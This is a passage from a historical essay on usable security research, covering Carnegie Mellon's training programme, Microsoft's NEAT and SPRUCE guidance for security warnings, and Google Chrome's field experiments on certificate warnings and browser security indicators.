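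Few universities had a place for such people. Computer science departments could teach students how encryption works but rarely taught them how to run experiments on people, as the audience at the first SOUPS had pointed out. In October 2009 the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2009) announced that Carnegie Mellon had won a five-year NSF grant for a doctoral programme in usable privacy and security. Cranor hoped its students would produce solutions to "ongoing tensions between security, privacy, and usability."

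The National Science Foundation funded the programme through its Division of Graduate Education, under a scheme for training scientists across disciplines, rather than through Cyber Trust. An estimate of usable security's share of funding that counted only the security programmes would therefore miss the largest of Carnegie Mellon's five awards.

In the award's abstract, the researchers blamed many privacy and security failures on badly designed interfaces and on systems that ignore the needs and skills of the people who run them, much as Adams and Sasse had done ten years earlier. They also claimed that human failure accounts for 60% of security breaches, but gave no source.

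In *Join us!*, the CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory (CUPS) told applicants to apply to one of the university's existing doctoral programmes and mention their interest in the lab. Its members at the time came from Engineering and Public Policy and from Computation, Organizations and Society. They took their own department's courses and others in security, privacy, human–computer interaction, artificial intelligence, economics and psychology. In autumn 2009 Cranor taught CUPS's *Usable Privacy and Security*, a twice-weekly introduction to usability problems in privacy and security. The lab also held seminars or informal meetings every week or two.

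The arrangement let students learn methods from several disciplines and still earn a degree that an ordinary department would recognise. But the fellowships were open only to US citizens and permanent residents, so the lab had to find other funding for students from abroad.

By 2010 the group was large enough to run big studies. DREU's *meet the team*, a visiting undergraduate's page, lists five doctoral students from three programmes, a research scientist and three undergraduates. IGERT's *Making passwords more secure and easier to remember* describes one study from this period, which compared five sets of password rules. Administrators often require symbols and numbers, but they knew little about whether the rules produced stronger passwords or just drove people to write them down. Cranor, Lujo Bauer, Nicolas Christin and their students measured how predictable the passwords were under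 each set of rules, how people coped and how they felt about it. They found that several common beliefs about password rules were wrong, and recommended rules that would produce strong passwords without unduly burdening people.

Two of the five students, Saranga Komanduri and Richard Shay, went on to write theses about passwords. The password research led to a CHI paper and advice for administrators, and the two students learned how to measure password strength.

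Cranor's *Academic Genealogy* lists her former students and their employers when she compiled it. Of those who finished between 2013 and 2016, Kelley was at Google, Shay at Lincoln Labs, Komanduri at the data company Civis Analytics, Rebecca Balebako at the policy research organisation RAND, Pedro Leon at the Central Bank of Mexico and Cristian Bravo-Lillo at RSEduca. Google is the only large software vendor among these six employers, but the list doesn't show where anyone worked earlier or later.

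Companies later provided some funding. Facebook Research's *Abigail Marsh* records a 2015 fellowship for a student of Cranor's who was studying how parents and teenagers make privacy decisions, and its *Jessica Colnago* records another in 2018. Carnegie Mellon also started a master's degree in privacy engineering, which the university's *Cranor elevated to University Professor* (2023) calls the world's first. A master's degree is more suitable than a doctorate for a company that needs someone to build privacy features, since doctoral students spend years learning to do original research.

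The NSF also funded a second training programme that touched on the subject, at the University of Illinois at Chicago. IGERT's *New interdisciplinary courses developed* reports that the programme created three courses, one of them on human factors, and that teachers from different disciplines taught each course together.

Doctoral programmes reach few people, and usable security was slow to enter ordinary computing courses. When the University of North Carolina at Charlotte began a project on security education in 2015, its researchers noted in CPS-VO's *Transforming Usable Security and Privacy Education* that very few lessons from usable security research reached computing students. Teachers had few materials and had not agreed on what students should learn. Motti (2026), who designed a 15-week graduate course in usable privacy at George Mason University, still describes privacy education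 as often "fragmented, theory-heavy, or detached from real-world applications". Most software developers have never worked in a lab like Cranor's, so those who weren't taught usable security in their courses have to learn it at work or do without it.

### Three careers and the grants behind them

Rob Reeder, Serge Egelman and Hazim Almuhimedi all earned doctorates at Carnegie Mellon and worked on the kind of warning or prompt that software vendors show their customers. The dates rule out the training grant as an explanation for Reeder's career and almost rule it out for Egelman's.

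Reeder finished in 2008, according to Cranor's list of graduates, the year before the training grant started. His work already targeted a vendor's product, Microsoft's Windows XP. In *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (2008), Reeder, Bauer and colleagues tested a new way of showing who may open which files. In a study with 36 people, it vastly outperformed the Windows XP file-permissions screen on a wide range of tasks. Reeder then joined Microsoft as a usable security researcher in its Trustworthy Computing division. He moved to Google in 2013, according to Google Research's *Robert W. Reeder*.

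Egelman finished in 2009, and the training grant began on 15 August of that year, so it can have covered a few months of his studies at most. The earlier award for research on trust decisions, which ran from 2005 to 2010, is a better candidate. Its abstract, the National Science Foundation's *Supporting Trust Decisions*, promised new software and design patterns (reusable solutions to common design problems). Egelman's thesis is about design patterns for the signs that tell people whether to trust a website. The record names no students, so this is an inference from the subject and the dates.

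In December 2015, a German university added a design pattern from his thesis to its online pattern library, under the name *The Absence of Indicators*. The pattern is to mark what is unsafe and leave the rest unmarked, because an attacker gains by copying a sign of safety but has much less reason to fake a warning. Egelman later examined a vendor's product from the outside, in the SOUPS paper on Android permissions.

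Of the three, only Almuhimedi's doctoral studies could have overlapped with the training grant for years. He finished in December 2017, more than three years after the grant ended, and Cranor does not list him among her doctoral graduates. There is no record of whether he held one of the grant's fellowships. In *Helping Smartphone Users Manage their Privacy through Nudges* (2017), Almuhimedi tested messages that show people how apps have used their personal information and prompt them to check their settings. In three studies, the messages got people to review their settings, but people paid less attention as the messages kept coming. They were more likely to respond again if a message contained something new, such as an app not mentioned before. Almuhimedi recommended that the makers of phone operating systems build in such messages. While a student, he also co-wrote a study of Chrome's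 malware warning with Reeder and Consolvo at Google.

Reeder's career in particular shows that the field was producing people vendors wanted to hire before it had a formal training programme. Ordinary research grants can pay for doctoral students too. In their closing report to the National Science Foundation, the researchers on the home storage project mentioned the unusually large number of students who had worked on it. They also claimed to have helped convince many of them to choose careers in technology and academia, without saying how they knew. The training grant probably enlarged the group and broadened what its students learned, but neither effect can be measured from the careers of three people.

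### What researchers think the money achieved

Apu Kapadia of Indiana University represented usable security on the NSF's anniversary panel in June 2022, after discussing it with Cranor and Jean Camp, a colleague who studies how people understand risk. He described four milestones. Researchers had recognised that usability was a problem and stopped blaming users. They had begun to study it systematically, using social science methods that computer scientists had never learned. They had started working with social scientists, which the NSF encouraged in its letters to applicants. Most recently, they had begun studying people earlier research had left out, such as blind people, prisoners and victims of domestic violence.

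Kapadia joked that he was scared to reread some of his early articles, and he thinks the methods have improved dramatically. That is easier to accept for experimental design than for statistics, given the errors in the audited SOUPS papers.

He also gave examples of what systematic study had found. People who get more control over their privacy settings may share more. In his own research, a message asking whether a photo might infringe someone's privacy made people more likely to share it, on average. A vendor who added that message because it seemed sensible would have increased the sharing it was meant to discourage, so the research was useful even though it produced no new feature.

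All four milestones are changes in what researchers do, whereas other speakers on the panel described changes in products. Trent Jaeger, who covered operating systems and other infrastructure, said that commercial systems including Android had adopted strict access controls first developed for the military. Tadayoshi Kohno credited NSF-funded research with making millions of cars more secure. Kapadia mentioned progress on warnings and privacy interfaces but named no product that the research had changed. All three were researchers describing their own fields at a celebration held by their funder.

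When someone in the audience asked about failures, Kapadia returned to Whitten and Tygar's paper and said that Johnny still can't encrypt, since even a computer scientist needs a good deal of effort to set up secure email. He concluded that researchers had underestimated a very hard problem.

Kapadia's main complaint was that reviewers rejected many papers for not being technically new enough, and he wanted the community to give up its "obsession with technical novelty". He said that usable security researchers mostly try to solve people's problems scientifically, not to invent an amazing algorithm. He asked reviewers with a systems background to consider the overall impact of the work.

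He was talking about papers, not grant applications, but a researcher whose papers keep getting rejected has less to show the next funder. A preference for novelty also puts follow-on work at a disadvantage. Someone who tests an existing warning on a different group of people, or finds out why a company's version of a published design failed, may help users a good deal without inventing anything.

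Kohno's account of car security shows how follow-up studies can be useful. From about 2008, his group and one in San Diego studied two cars of the same model and found a way to control the engine and brakes from anywhere in the world. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek later evaluated similar attacks on other cars. Kohno credited these later studies with pushing the industry and the government to pay more attention, though a reviewer looking only for a new technique would have had grounds to reject them.

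## A central advisory team: Microsoft

Rob Reeder studied Windows screens at Carnegie Mellon, then moved to Microsoft, where he advised the engineers who built them. He joined a central team, one that advises many product groups but does not own a product. A few people on such a team can influence many products if engineers in other departments take their advice.

### Security becomes company policy

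The team was part of Trustworthy Computing, an initiative that Bill Gates announced in a memo to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002. In the memo, reproduced in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates cited the previous year's widely publicised viruses and told staff to choose security when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues. The previous December, Michael Howard, co-author of a book on writing secure code, had helped explain software vulnerabilities to Gates at a two-hour meeting and given him a copy of the book. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it and loved it.

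Gates wrote mainly about flaws in software, not about users' mistakes. He hoped Microsoft's products would eventually be so secure that customers never had to worry about security, which would leave little need for warnings.

Microsoft turned the memo into routine work through the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the SDL as a set of security tasks added to each phase of software development. Engineers list possible threats while designing a product, scan the code for flaws while writing it, and then review and test it. The SDL has been mandatory since 2004, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the company credits it with reducing the number of vulnerabilities found in its main products after release, a count that does not include confusing warnings.

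### Sixty shoppers and two browsers

Firefox 2 and Microsoft's Internet Explorer 7 had begun to interrupt people with a warning when they were about to open a known phishing site, a fake site built to steal passwords or card numbers. Meanwhile, Cranor's lab at Carnegie Mellon was testing whether these warnings worked (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, *You've Been Warned*, 2008).

They recruited 60 people in Pittsburgh for what they described as a study of online shopping. Each participant bought a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an electronics seller on eBay, using their own email account and credit card. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a forged email threatening to cancel the order unless the participant followed a link to a fake site. Microsoft helped by adding the fake sites to the list that triggered its warnings. Participants clicked the link in 94 of the 106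 emails that got past spam filters.

| Warning | Participants | Followed a fake link | Entered information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2, interrupting | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer 7, interrupting | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer 7, not interrupting | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Internet Explorer showed its non-interrupting warning, a small pop-up box, on sites that it had flagged as suspicious but that nobody had confirmed as fake. The box could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing at that moment dismissed it by accident. It did no better than no warning at all. Of the 39 people who saw an interrupting warning, 30 left the fake site. (Egelman and colleagues put the share at 79%, but the counts in their table give 77%.)

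Firefox's warning worked better largely because it was unfamiliar. Internet Explorer's phishing warning looked similar to its warning for expired certificates, like the one in the electricity bill example. Half the people who saw Internet Explorer's phishing warning thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those who saw Firefox's. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it. "Oh, I always ignore those," one said. Only half the Internet Explorer group understood what the warning meant, compared with 17 of the 20 Firefox users.

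Some people stayed safe without understanding the warnings. Two Internet Explorer users closed the window, which was the safe choice, without reading the warning. They went back to the email and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times before concluding that the site was broken. About a third of the people who heeded a warning still believed that Amazon or eBay had sent the email and would now cancel their order.

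Participants used the browser they already had, so Egelman and colleagues did not assign the warnings at random. The two interrupting warnings also differed in layout and wording, and Firefox dimmed the fake site behind its message. Familiarity is a well-supported explanation for the gap, but confirming it would take an experiment that changed one feature at a time.

In July 2007, before the study was published, Egelman sent early results to a World Wide Web Consortium group working on browser security. Beltzner, who worked at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, replied within the hour to ask whether the wording had made a difference (Beltzner 2007). Egelman then took the findings to Microsoft in person. Hong, a co-author of the study, wrote on a Communications of the ACM blog that Egelman had interned there and helped design the interface for Internet Explorer's new phishing warnings.

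Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part III*, by the browser's security manager, presented the first version in July 2008. It had a link to the user's home page and another labelled "Disregard and continue". Security people complained that it was still too easy to click through. Glover's *IE8 Security Part VIII* describes the revision of February 2009, which showed only the link to the home page. To continue to the dangerous site, users had to click "More information" and then find the other link at the bottom.

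Glover credited outside feedback for the change but did not name Egelman, so it is unclear which parts were his. It is also not known how well the new page worked. Microsoft's *Real-World Protection With IE8's SmartScreen Filter* reported more than 70 million blocks in the four months after release, but that figure does not show how many people went ahead anyway. Still, within about a year of the study's publication, Egelman had helped to change the product it criticised.

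### Sixty-eight points on a card

An internship improved one screen in one product, but Microsoft had many products with their own prompts. The Usable Security team in Trustworthy Computing tried to help the engineers responsible for all of them. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, by Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, describes the team's approach.

A group of Microsoft's security and usability experts first invited product teams to present their plans for security features. Engineers repeatedly needed to know when to interrupt the user and what to put in the dialog box. The group then collected what researchers and colleagues knew about the subject. This was difficult because the ideas competed and there were many gaps. The group also thought the published literature was too remote from engineers' daily work.

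The result was a 24-page paper with 68 pieces of advice arranged in three levels. The team showed it to a few engineers, who clearly had no time to read it. The engineers also had to make their software fast, reliable, translatable, accessible and compatible with older versions. Usable security was a small part of both security and usability, so they had very little time for it.

So the team cut the paper down to four letters. NEAT means that a security warning should be:

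- **Necessary.** The software should interrupt only if it has to involve the user. Sometimes it can take a safe course by itself or put the question off.
- **Explained.** The warning should describe the decision and give the user everything needed to make it well.
- **Actionable.** There should be steps that a real person could follow to reach the right decision, both when there is an attack and when there isn't.
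- **Tested.** Many people should look at the warning, and the team should run formal usability tests.

A second acronym listed what "explained" requires. It began as CHARGES, which the team printed on the back of a wallet-sized card with NEAT on the front, and then became CHARGE US. By 2011, Reeder and colleagues had replaced it with SPRUCE: source, process, risk, unique knowledge, choices and evidence. This cut the elements from eight to six, mostly by merging the user's options, the recommendation and the consequences of each option into "choices".

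### One dialog, rewritten

Microsoft had its own notorious dialog to learn from. Before the second service pack for Windows XP, Internet Explorer often showed a box asking whether to install an extra program that a web page needed. Nodder reports in *Gaining User Trust*, a 2012 article in the magazine of the user experience association UXPA, that about 40% of users always clicked "No", another 40% always clicked "Yes", and the rest chose according to how they felt at the time. Few people understood the text about "signing" and "authenticity". Some companies gave their programs long names that included an instruction to click "Yes", because the name was the only text in the box they controlled.

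Suppose a cinema's website needs a video player from a company called WidgetWorks. NEAT's first requirement is to consider whether the browser has to ask at all. The old box could appear when the user had only opened a page. The browser could instead wait until the user clicks on the video, and it could block known malicious programs without asking.

If a question remains, SPRUCE gives the engineer six things to put in it. Under the heading "Install WidgetWorks Player?", the new box might read:

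| Element | What the engineer supplies | Text in the new box |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What raised the question, and what the user is being asked to trust | The City Cinema page is trying to install a program called WidgetWorks Player. |
| Process | Steps towards a good decision | Check that you know the publisher. If you don't, choose "Don't install". |
| Risk | What could go wrong | A harmful program could read your files and record your passwords. |
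| Unique knowledge | What the user knows and the computer doesn't | Did you come to this page to watch a video? |
| Choices | The options, a recommendation and what each option does | Don't install (recommended): the page opens without its video. Install: the program runs on your computer. |
| Evidence | Facts to weigh | Publisher: WidgetWorks Ltd. VeriSign has checked this name, but not whether the program is safe. |

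The line about evidence corrects a mistake Microsoft had found in its own tests, where people assumed that a signed program was safe when the signature only confirmed who had made it.

The new box is also actionable. Someone who doesn't know WidgetWorks can refuse, and if the program was honest, they lose only a trailer. To meet the last requirement, the team would have to test the box on outsiders, once with an honest program and once with a malicious one.

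This version follows both lists, but it is a lot of text for someone who wants to watch a trailer. The box that Microsoft shipped in the service pack, years before NEAT, was shorter. It had a question at the top, the facts about the program and its developer, a coloured icon for the level of risk, and buttons labelled with verbs. Even test participants who skipped the text hesitated when they saw a button that said "Install". Nodder reports, without giving figures, that many more people understood the shipped version.

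Appearance mattered in the phishing study too. Nineteen of the 20 Firefox users understood their choices, although only 13 had read a warning all the way through. SPRUCE deals mainly with what a warning should contain, and neither list has a letter for making a serious warning look different from a routine one. The main weakness of Internet Explorer 7's phishing warning was that it looked too much like routine warnings. An engineer could have answered yes to every question on the card and still made the same mistake, unless testing caught it.

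### Whether engineers used it

To make the advice easy to pick up, the team supplemented the card with a one-hour talk, slides with worked examples, a checklist, and a "bug bar" for ranking usable security problems by priority. Reeder and colleagues write that product teams at Microsoft were using the guidance and that it had raised awareness of the subject. They also found that engineers remembered the acronym, "or at least remember that there is an acronym."

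Reeder and colleagues do not name a product whose warnings changed, count the teams that used the checklist, or report a test in which users did better with a NEAT warning than with the one it replaced. The guidance includes an instruction to test warnings, but they published no test of the guidance itself. They could have compared warnings from product groups that took the class with warnings from groups that didn't, and measured what users chose.

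Advice in the SDL had a better chance of reaching every product, and NEAT was included. Microsoft's *Phase 2*, the 2012 instructions for designing software, lists it near the end as a security recommendation, below the mandatory requirements. Reeder and colleagues had asked for formal usability testing, but the SDL's test is weaker, requiring only that several engineers have reviewed the warning. In *Computer Security*, a University of Edinburgh lecture on NEAT and SPRUCE, Vaniea sets a higher standard and asks whether the team has tried the warning on someone outside the team.

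Microsoft's *Appendix Q*, which lists tasks for teams that released software in short cycles, does not mention NEAT by name. It recommends reviewing user interface specifications but requires code scanning and privacy reviews. Akraino, an open-source project outside Microsoft, copied the NEAT recommendation into its security checklist but did not mark it, or most of the other design recommendations, as applying to its first release.

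The same 2012 instructions did include one compulsory step that probably helped users more. Teams running an online service had to confirm that its pages triggered no browser security warnings. A company that follows this rule keeps its certificate renewed, so a customer paying a bill doesn't have to decide whether to trust the site. The rule applies the "necessary" in NEAT by making the people who can fix the problem responsible for it, and a team can check that it has been followed without judging the wording of a warning.

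### After the 2014 reorganisation

In September 2014, during the largest layoffs in its history, Microsoft cut an undisclosed number of jobs in Trustworthy Computing. The remaining staff were to join the cloud and business software division and the legal affairs division, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014). *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014) notes that this separated the security and privacy teams.

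Scott Charney, who ran the group and designed the changes, denied that Microsoft was losing interest in security. In Microsoft's *Looking Forward*, he argued that the company's central processes, built for boxed products released every three years, were not enough for online services that changed constantly. He kept company-wide control of the SDL but wanted his staff to work more closely with the engineers. He did not mention the Usable Security team. Reeder had left for Google the year before, and it is not clear whether the rest of the team stayed together, moved or lost their jobs.

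Ten years later Microsoft tried central advice again. Microsoft's *Secure by design* introduces a toolkit for anyone who designs or builds its products. The company tested the toolkit with 20 product teams and released it to all employees in November 2024. Like the NEAT team, its creators wanted to help colleagues who were not security specialists, and they also made cards, this time to start conversations.

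The toolkit covers tasks such as logging in, recovering a locked account and granting permissions, as well as warnings. It also has designers treat the attacker as a kind of user and work out what a criminal would try to do with each feature. NEAT asked engineers to consider malicious situations, but only from the point of view of the person reading the warning. The toolkit's creators also want product teams to set measurable targets for how well users complete security tasks. Microsoft offers coaching as well as training.

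Microsoft gives examples of groups that have changed how they work, such as by adding security checks to design reviews, but it has not published figures on whether users now make fewer mistakes. Its main example comes from Teams, its workplace chat program, where attackers posed as legitimate contacts to get people to hand over passwords or click on malicious links. Microsoft concluded that its warnings had not been prominent or clear enough. More than ten years earlier, the company had produced a wallet card with advice on clear warnings. Teams now warns people about suspicious messages from outside their organisation and shows the sender's real email address.

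## An embedded team: Google Chrome

Microsoft's advisers could give an engineer a card, but the engineer still decided what the warning looked like. At Google, the people who studied the warnings in the Chrome browser also wrote the code for them. They were an embedded team, one that writes and ships code in one product, and they could test a new warning on a small share of Chrome's users before releasing it to everyone.

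Adriana Porter Felt, who published as Adrienne, led the team. Felt earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, with a dissertation on whether the permission systems in Android and Chrome were useful to developers or users. She then joined Google's security research group to study how people react to browser warnings, and later moved to Chrome as a software engineer. According to a 2017 IEEE Computer Society profile, she built interfaces, designed experiments, analysed large amounts of data and managed people. Microsoft had divided those jobs between its advisers and its product groups.

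The team, which calls itself Enamel, describes its work in *Security UX*, a page published by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It works on warnings about malicious sites and downloads, help with passwords, the display of web addresses, and permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before software takes it. The team wrote there that people ignored its malware warnings nearly a fifth of the time, although the warnings were rarely wrong, and that it had no figures on how well its permission prompts worked. Two Google researchers, Sunny Consolvo and Rob Reeder, worked with Felt on most of the studies that followed.

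### Measuring real warnings

Chrome's users ignored certificate warnings most, the kind that the customer with the electricity bill saw. Laboratory studies, which Akhawe and Felt (2013) review in *Alice in Warningland*, had suggested for years that they would. In the 2009 study *Crying Wolf*, a group including Egelman, Almuhimedi and Cranor had 100 people look up information on websites that set off a certificate warning. On their bank's site, 90% of Internet Explorer 7 users and 55% of Firefox 3 users clicked through. The shares were higher on a university library's site. Fewer than half of the 409 people in the group's online survey had said they would continue.

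A replication published at SOUPS in 2011 found that most people again clicked through the warnings, but more than 40% of its participants said the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Such studies could not show what people did at home.

Akhawe was a Berkeley student interning at Mozilla and Felt worked at Google, so together they could add counters to both Firefox and Chrome. The browsers sent the counts back as telemetry, the usage data that installed software reports to its maker. In May and June 2013 Akhawe and Felt recorded 25,405,944 warnings. They reported the clickthrough rate, the share of warnings after which the user continues to the site. The adherence rate is the share after which the user takes the safe option instead.

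| Warning | Clickthrough in Firefox | Clickthrough in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of these six figures contradict the old joke in computer security that users who have to choose between security and dancing pigs will pick the pigs every time. The sixth was for Chrome's own certificate warning, and publishing it gave Google a good reason to work on that warning.

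The comparison with Firefox is weaker than it looks from the totals. Chrome's certificate figure comes from 16.7 million warnings, but Firefox's comes from 10,976, all shown to users of pre-release versions. Firefox also remembered when a user had accepted a site's faulty certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would therefore have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome's rate also leaves out some sensitive sites, including PayPal and Twitter, where users had no way past the warning. If people are more careful on such sites, this raises the rate. Akhawe and Felt estimated that the omission could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

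Still, people paid some attention to the warnings. Chrome users continued past 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57% of warnings about an expired certificate, which was the electricity company's mistake. Akhawe and Felt thought an expired certificate might surprise people more because it often appears on a site that has worked before.

### Six designs in ten days

To find out how much of the gap came from the warning's appearance, the team put Firefox's warning into Chrome, with its designer's permission. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports the field experiment, which randomly assigned Chrome users to see either the existing warning or one of six other designs. (SSL is the older name for the encryption that certificates support.) The team recorded 130,754 warnings from 22 to 31 August 2013.

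| Version shown in Chrome | Warnings | Clickthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's existing warning | 17,479 | 67.9% |
| The same with a drawing of a policeman | 17,977 | 68.9% |
| The same with a drawing of a criminal | 18,049 | 66.5% |
| The same with a red traffic light | 18,084 | 68.8% |
| Copy of Firefox's warning | 20,023 | 56.1% |
| The copy without its human figure | 19,297 | 55.9% |
| The copy in Google's house style | 19,845 | 55.8% |

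The team used the drawings to test a finding from psychology that people behave more responsibly when they see a picture of eyes watching them. The drawings made almost no difference, and neither did Google's house style, which the team had expected to make the warning easier to ignore.

Firefox's design lowered Chrome's clickthrough rate by 12 points, about a third of the gap between the browsers. The real Firefox warning also ended with a pop-up that turned back 15% of the people who reached it. If the pop-up had done the same in Chrome, it would have removed another 8 points (15% of 56.1). So the team estimated that design explained between a third and a half of the gap, though the upper figure depended on the pop-up, which it hadn't tested in Chrome. Other factors, such as differences between the people who choose each browser, had to explain the rest.

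The copy of Firefox's warning made people click twice to continue. Because 98% of those who clicked once also clicked again, the team ruled out the extra click and suspected the text, the layout or the choice of default button.

### The redesign

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tested the text and layout of Chrome's next warning separately in *Improving SSL Warnings*. Their main goal was a warning that people understood, and failing that, one that people obeyed.

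They wanted users to understand three things. The attacker is on the network and has nothing to do with the website. Only the data on that website is at risk, so someone who sees a warning on a bank's site should worry about their bank statements, not the documents on their computer. A false alarm is less likely on a well-run site, such as a bank's, because its certificate is rarely misconfigured.

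Published advice recommended text that was simple, short, free of jargon and specific about the danger. The old Chrome warning told users that the server had presented a certificate from an entity their operating system did not trust. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The change lowered the text's reading level from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade on a standard readability formula.

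The team tested this text against Chrome's old text and those of three other browsers, using the same plain layout for all five. It collected 7,537 survey responses from people who each answered a single question in order to read a website. One question asked which of two things might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, a hacker reading the email or the computer getting malware. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, compared with 37.7% with the old text, but this was no better than guessing.

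The new text did not help on the other two points. When respondents were asked what a hacker could see if the respondents ignored the warning at their bank's site, 18% correctly picked bank statements with the old text and 18% with the new one. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk. They rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, whichever browser's text they read.

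The team had more success with what it called opinionated design, visual design that makes the safe choice prominent and the unsafe one harder to find. The old warning presented the two choices as equally prominent buttons. In the new one, the button back to safety was bright blue, and users who wanted to continue had to click a grey "Advanced" link to reveal a second link. The team made the background grey because it reserved red for malware and phishing warnings, where false alarms are rare. In Internet Explorer 7, by contrast, serious warnings looked like routine ones.

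From 24 June to 24 July 2014, the team showed four versions to users of pre-release Chrome. One version put the new text into the old layout to separate the effect of the words from that of the design.

| Text | Design | Warnings | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow | 4,528 | 53.3% |

Felt's slides for *Improving SSL warnings* give 4,644 warnings for the grey version, while the paper gives 4,633. The calculation that follows uses the slides' number, but the choice doesn't affect the result.

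The complete redesign raised adherence by 58.3 − 30.9 = 27.4 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n for each group:

√(0.309 × 0.691 / 4,551 + 0.583 × 0.417 / 4,644) ≈ 0.010

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 25.4 to 29.4 points. For the new text in the old design, the difference is 1.2 points and the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.2. That interval includes zero, so the new text may have had no effect.

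The formula treats every warning as an independent decision. But Chrome assigned designs by user, so a person who opened the same misconfigured site every morning for a month contributed about thirty related decisions. The team reported that most people see at most one certificate warning a month, which limits the effect of repeat visits. Even if those visits had made the variance four times as large, the interval would only double in width, running from 23.5 to 31.3 points. The interval also covers only chance variation among English-speaking users of test versions, who may differ from other users.

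The grey version became the standard warning in Chrome 37 in August 2014. In the last month of the old warning, adherence was 37% over 24.7 million warnings. In the first weeks of the new one, it was 62% over 20.2 million, and around the end of the year it was still 61%. This comparison was not randomised, but the 25-point rise is close to what was predicted from the experiment, and it lasted about four months, which makes novelty a less likely explanation.

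The experiment can't show which design change caused the effect, because the blue button, the hidden link and the new picture were introduced together. The hidden link is worrying because some of its effect may come from people never finding it. The copy of Firefox's warning had suggested that an extra click alone stops only 2% of people. Felt and colleagues acknowledged this concern. They wanted to convince users, not trick them, and they watched Chrome's help forum for complaints from people who were stuck. They found none, but someone who gives up or opens another browser doesn't necessarily complain. Some participants in *Crying Wolf* had asked to switch browsers because they were stuck.

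It is also debatable whether 62% adherence is better than 37%. The browser cannot distinguish real threats from false alarms, and someone who obeys a false alarm loses access to a web page for no benefit. The team argued that it is safer to err on the side of caution, and that losing visitors gives a site a reason to fix its certificate. The second argument uses visitors to put pressure on site owners, which is defensible only if someone is also working to reduce false alarms.

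### Fewer false alarms

The team investigated more than 300 million certificate errors that Chrome users had met, according to the paper abstracts on Google Research's page *Adrienne Porter Felt*. The researchers read over 2,000 error reports by hand, then wrote rules that could diagnose two-thirds of reports automatically. They estimated that there were hundreds of millions of spurious warnings a month. More than half of the errors came from the user's own device or network rather than a badly run website.

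Felt's slides show that many of the errors had causes other than the webmasters' mistakes and real attacks she had once pictured. Some people's computers had the wrong date, which made valid certificates look out of date and caused a fifth of the errors on sites that instruct browsers to insist on encryption. Hotel and airport networks intercepted connections to show a login page, and schools, employers and antivirus programs intercepted them to filter content. Rewriting the warning would not have prevented any of these errors, but users could fix some of them, for example by correcting the clock. Chrome's engineers added warnings that named a cause the user could fix, and made other changes to the browser.

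The team also worked on the repeated warnings that had complicated the comparison with Firefox. Eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember that a user had accepted a faulty certificate. If the warning appears every time, people stop taking it seriously, but if it never appears again, a single mistaken acceptance is permanent. The team tested six policies over several months and put the best one into Chrome 45.

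A later survey asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had obeyed or ignored a real warning they had just seen. They gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no single problem, such as habit, that another redesign could fix, so another 25-point increase looked unlikely.

### The lock and the company name

Browsers interrupt people with warnings, but they show most security information as a small symbol beside the web address. Members of the team had met technically skilled people in India who didn't connect Chrome's symbols with security, and then found that one team member's sibling in America was just as confused.

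For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (2016), Felt, Reeder and colleagues therefore asked 1,329 people what the symbols meant, shortly after one had appeared in their own browser. A green lock marked a site that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Most people had at least a basic idea of what the lock meant, but many did not recognise the white symbol for plain HTTP, which lets anyone on the network read or change the page. The volunteers had mostly heard of the survey from technology websites, so the general public probably knew less.

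The team then tested forty icons and seven short labels on thousands of people. A symbol had to be legible on a phone and recognisable by shape alone, since 8% of men are colour-blind. Chrome had been using a green lock for a good connection and a red lock with a slash for a bad one. The team chose three new indicators, which shipped in Chrome 53. The survey tested whether people understood an icon when asked to look at it. The team left for later the question of whether people would notice it while buying something.

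Three years later the team tested the sign that was supposed to be the strongest of these. A company could pay extra for an extended-validation certificate, whose issuer spent days or weeks confirming which legal entity owned the site. Browsers then showed the company's name next to the address. Customers on a perfect copy of their bank's website were meant to notice that the name was missing.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid the name from 1% of Chrome's ordinary users for two weeks in January 2019 and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group had millions of browsers. They measured how long people stayed on these sites, how often they left, and how often they submitted a form, let Chrome fill in a credit card or downloaded a file. Hiding the name changed almost nothing. People who saw the name were more likely to click on it.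 Visits to one of the twenty largest sites fell slightly when the name was hidden, but one such difference among twenty sites can easily arise by chance.

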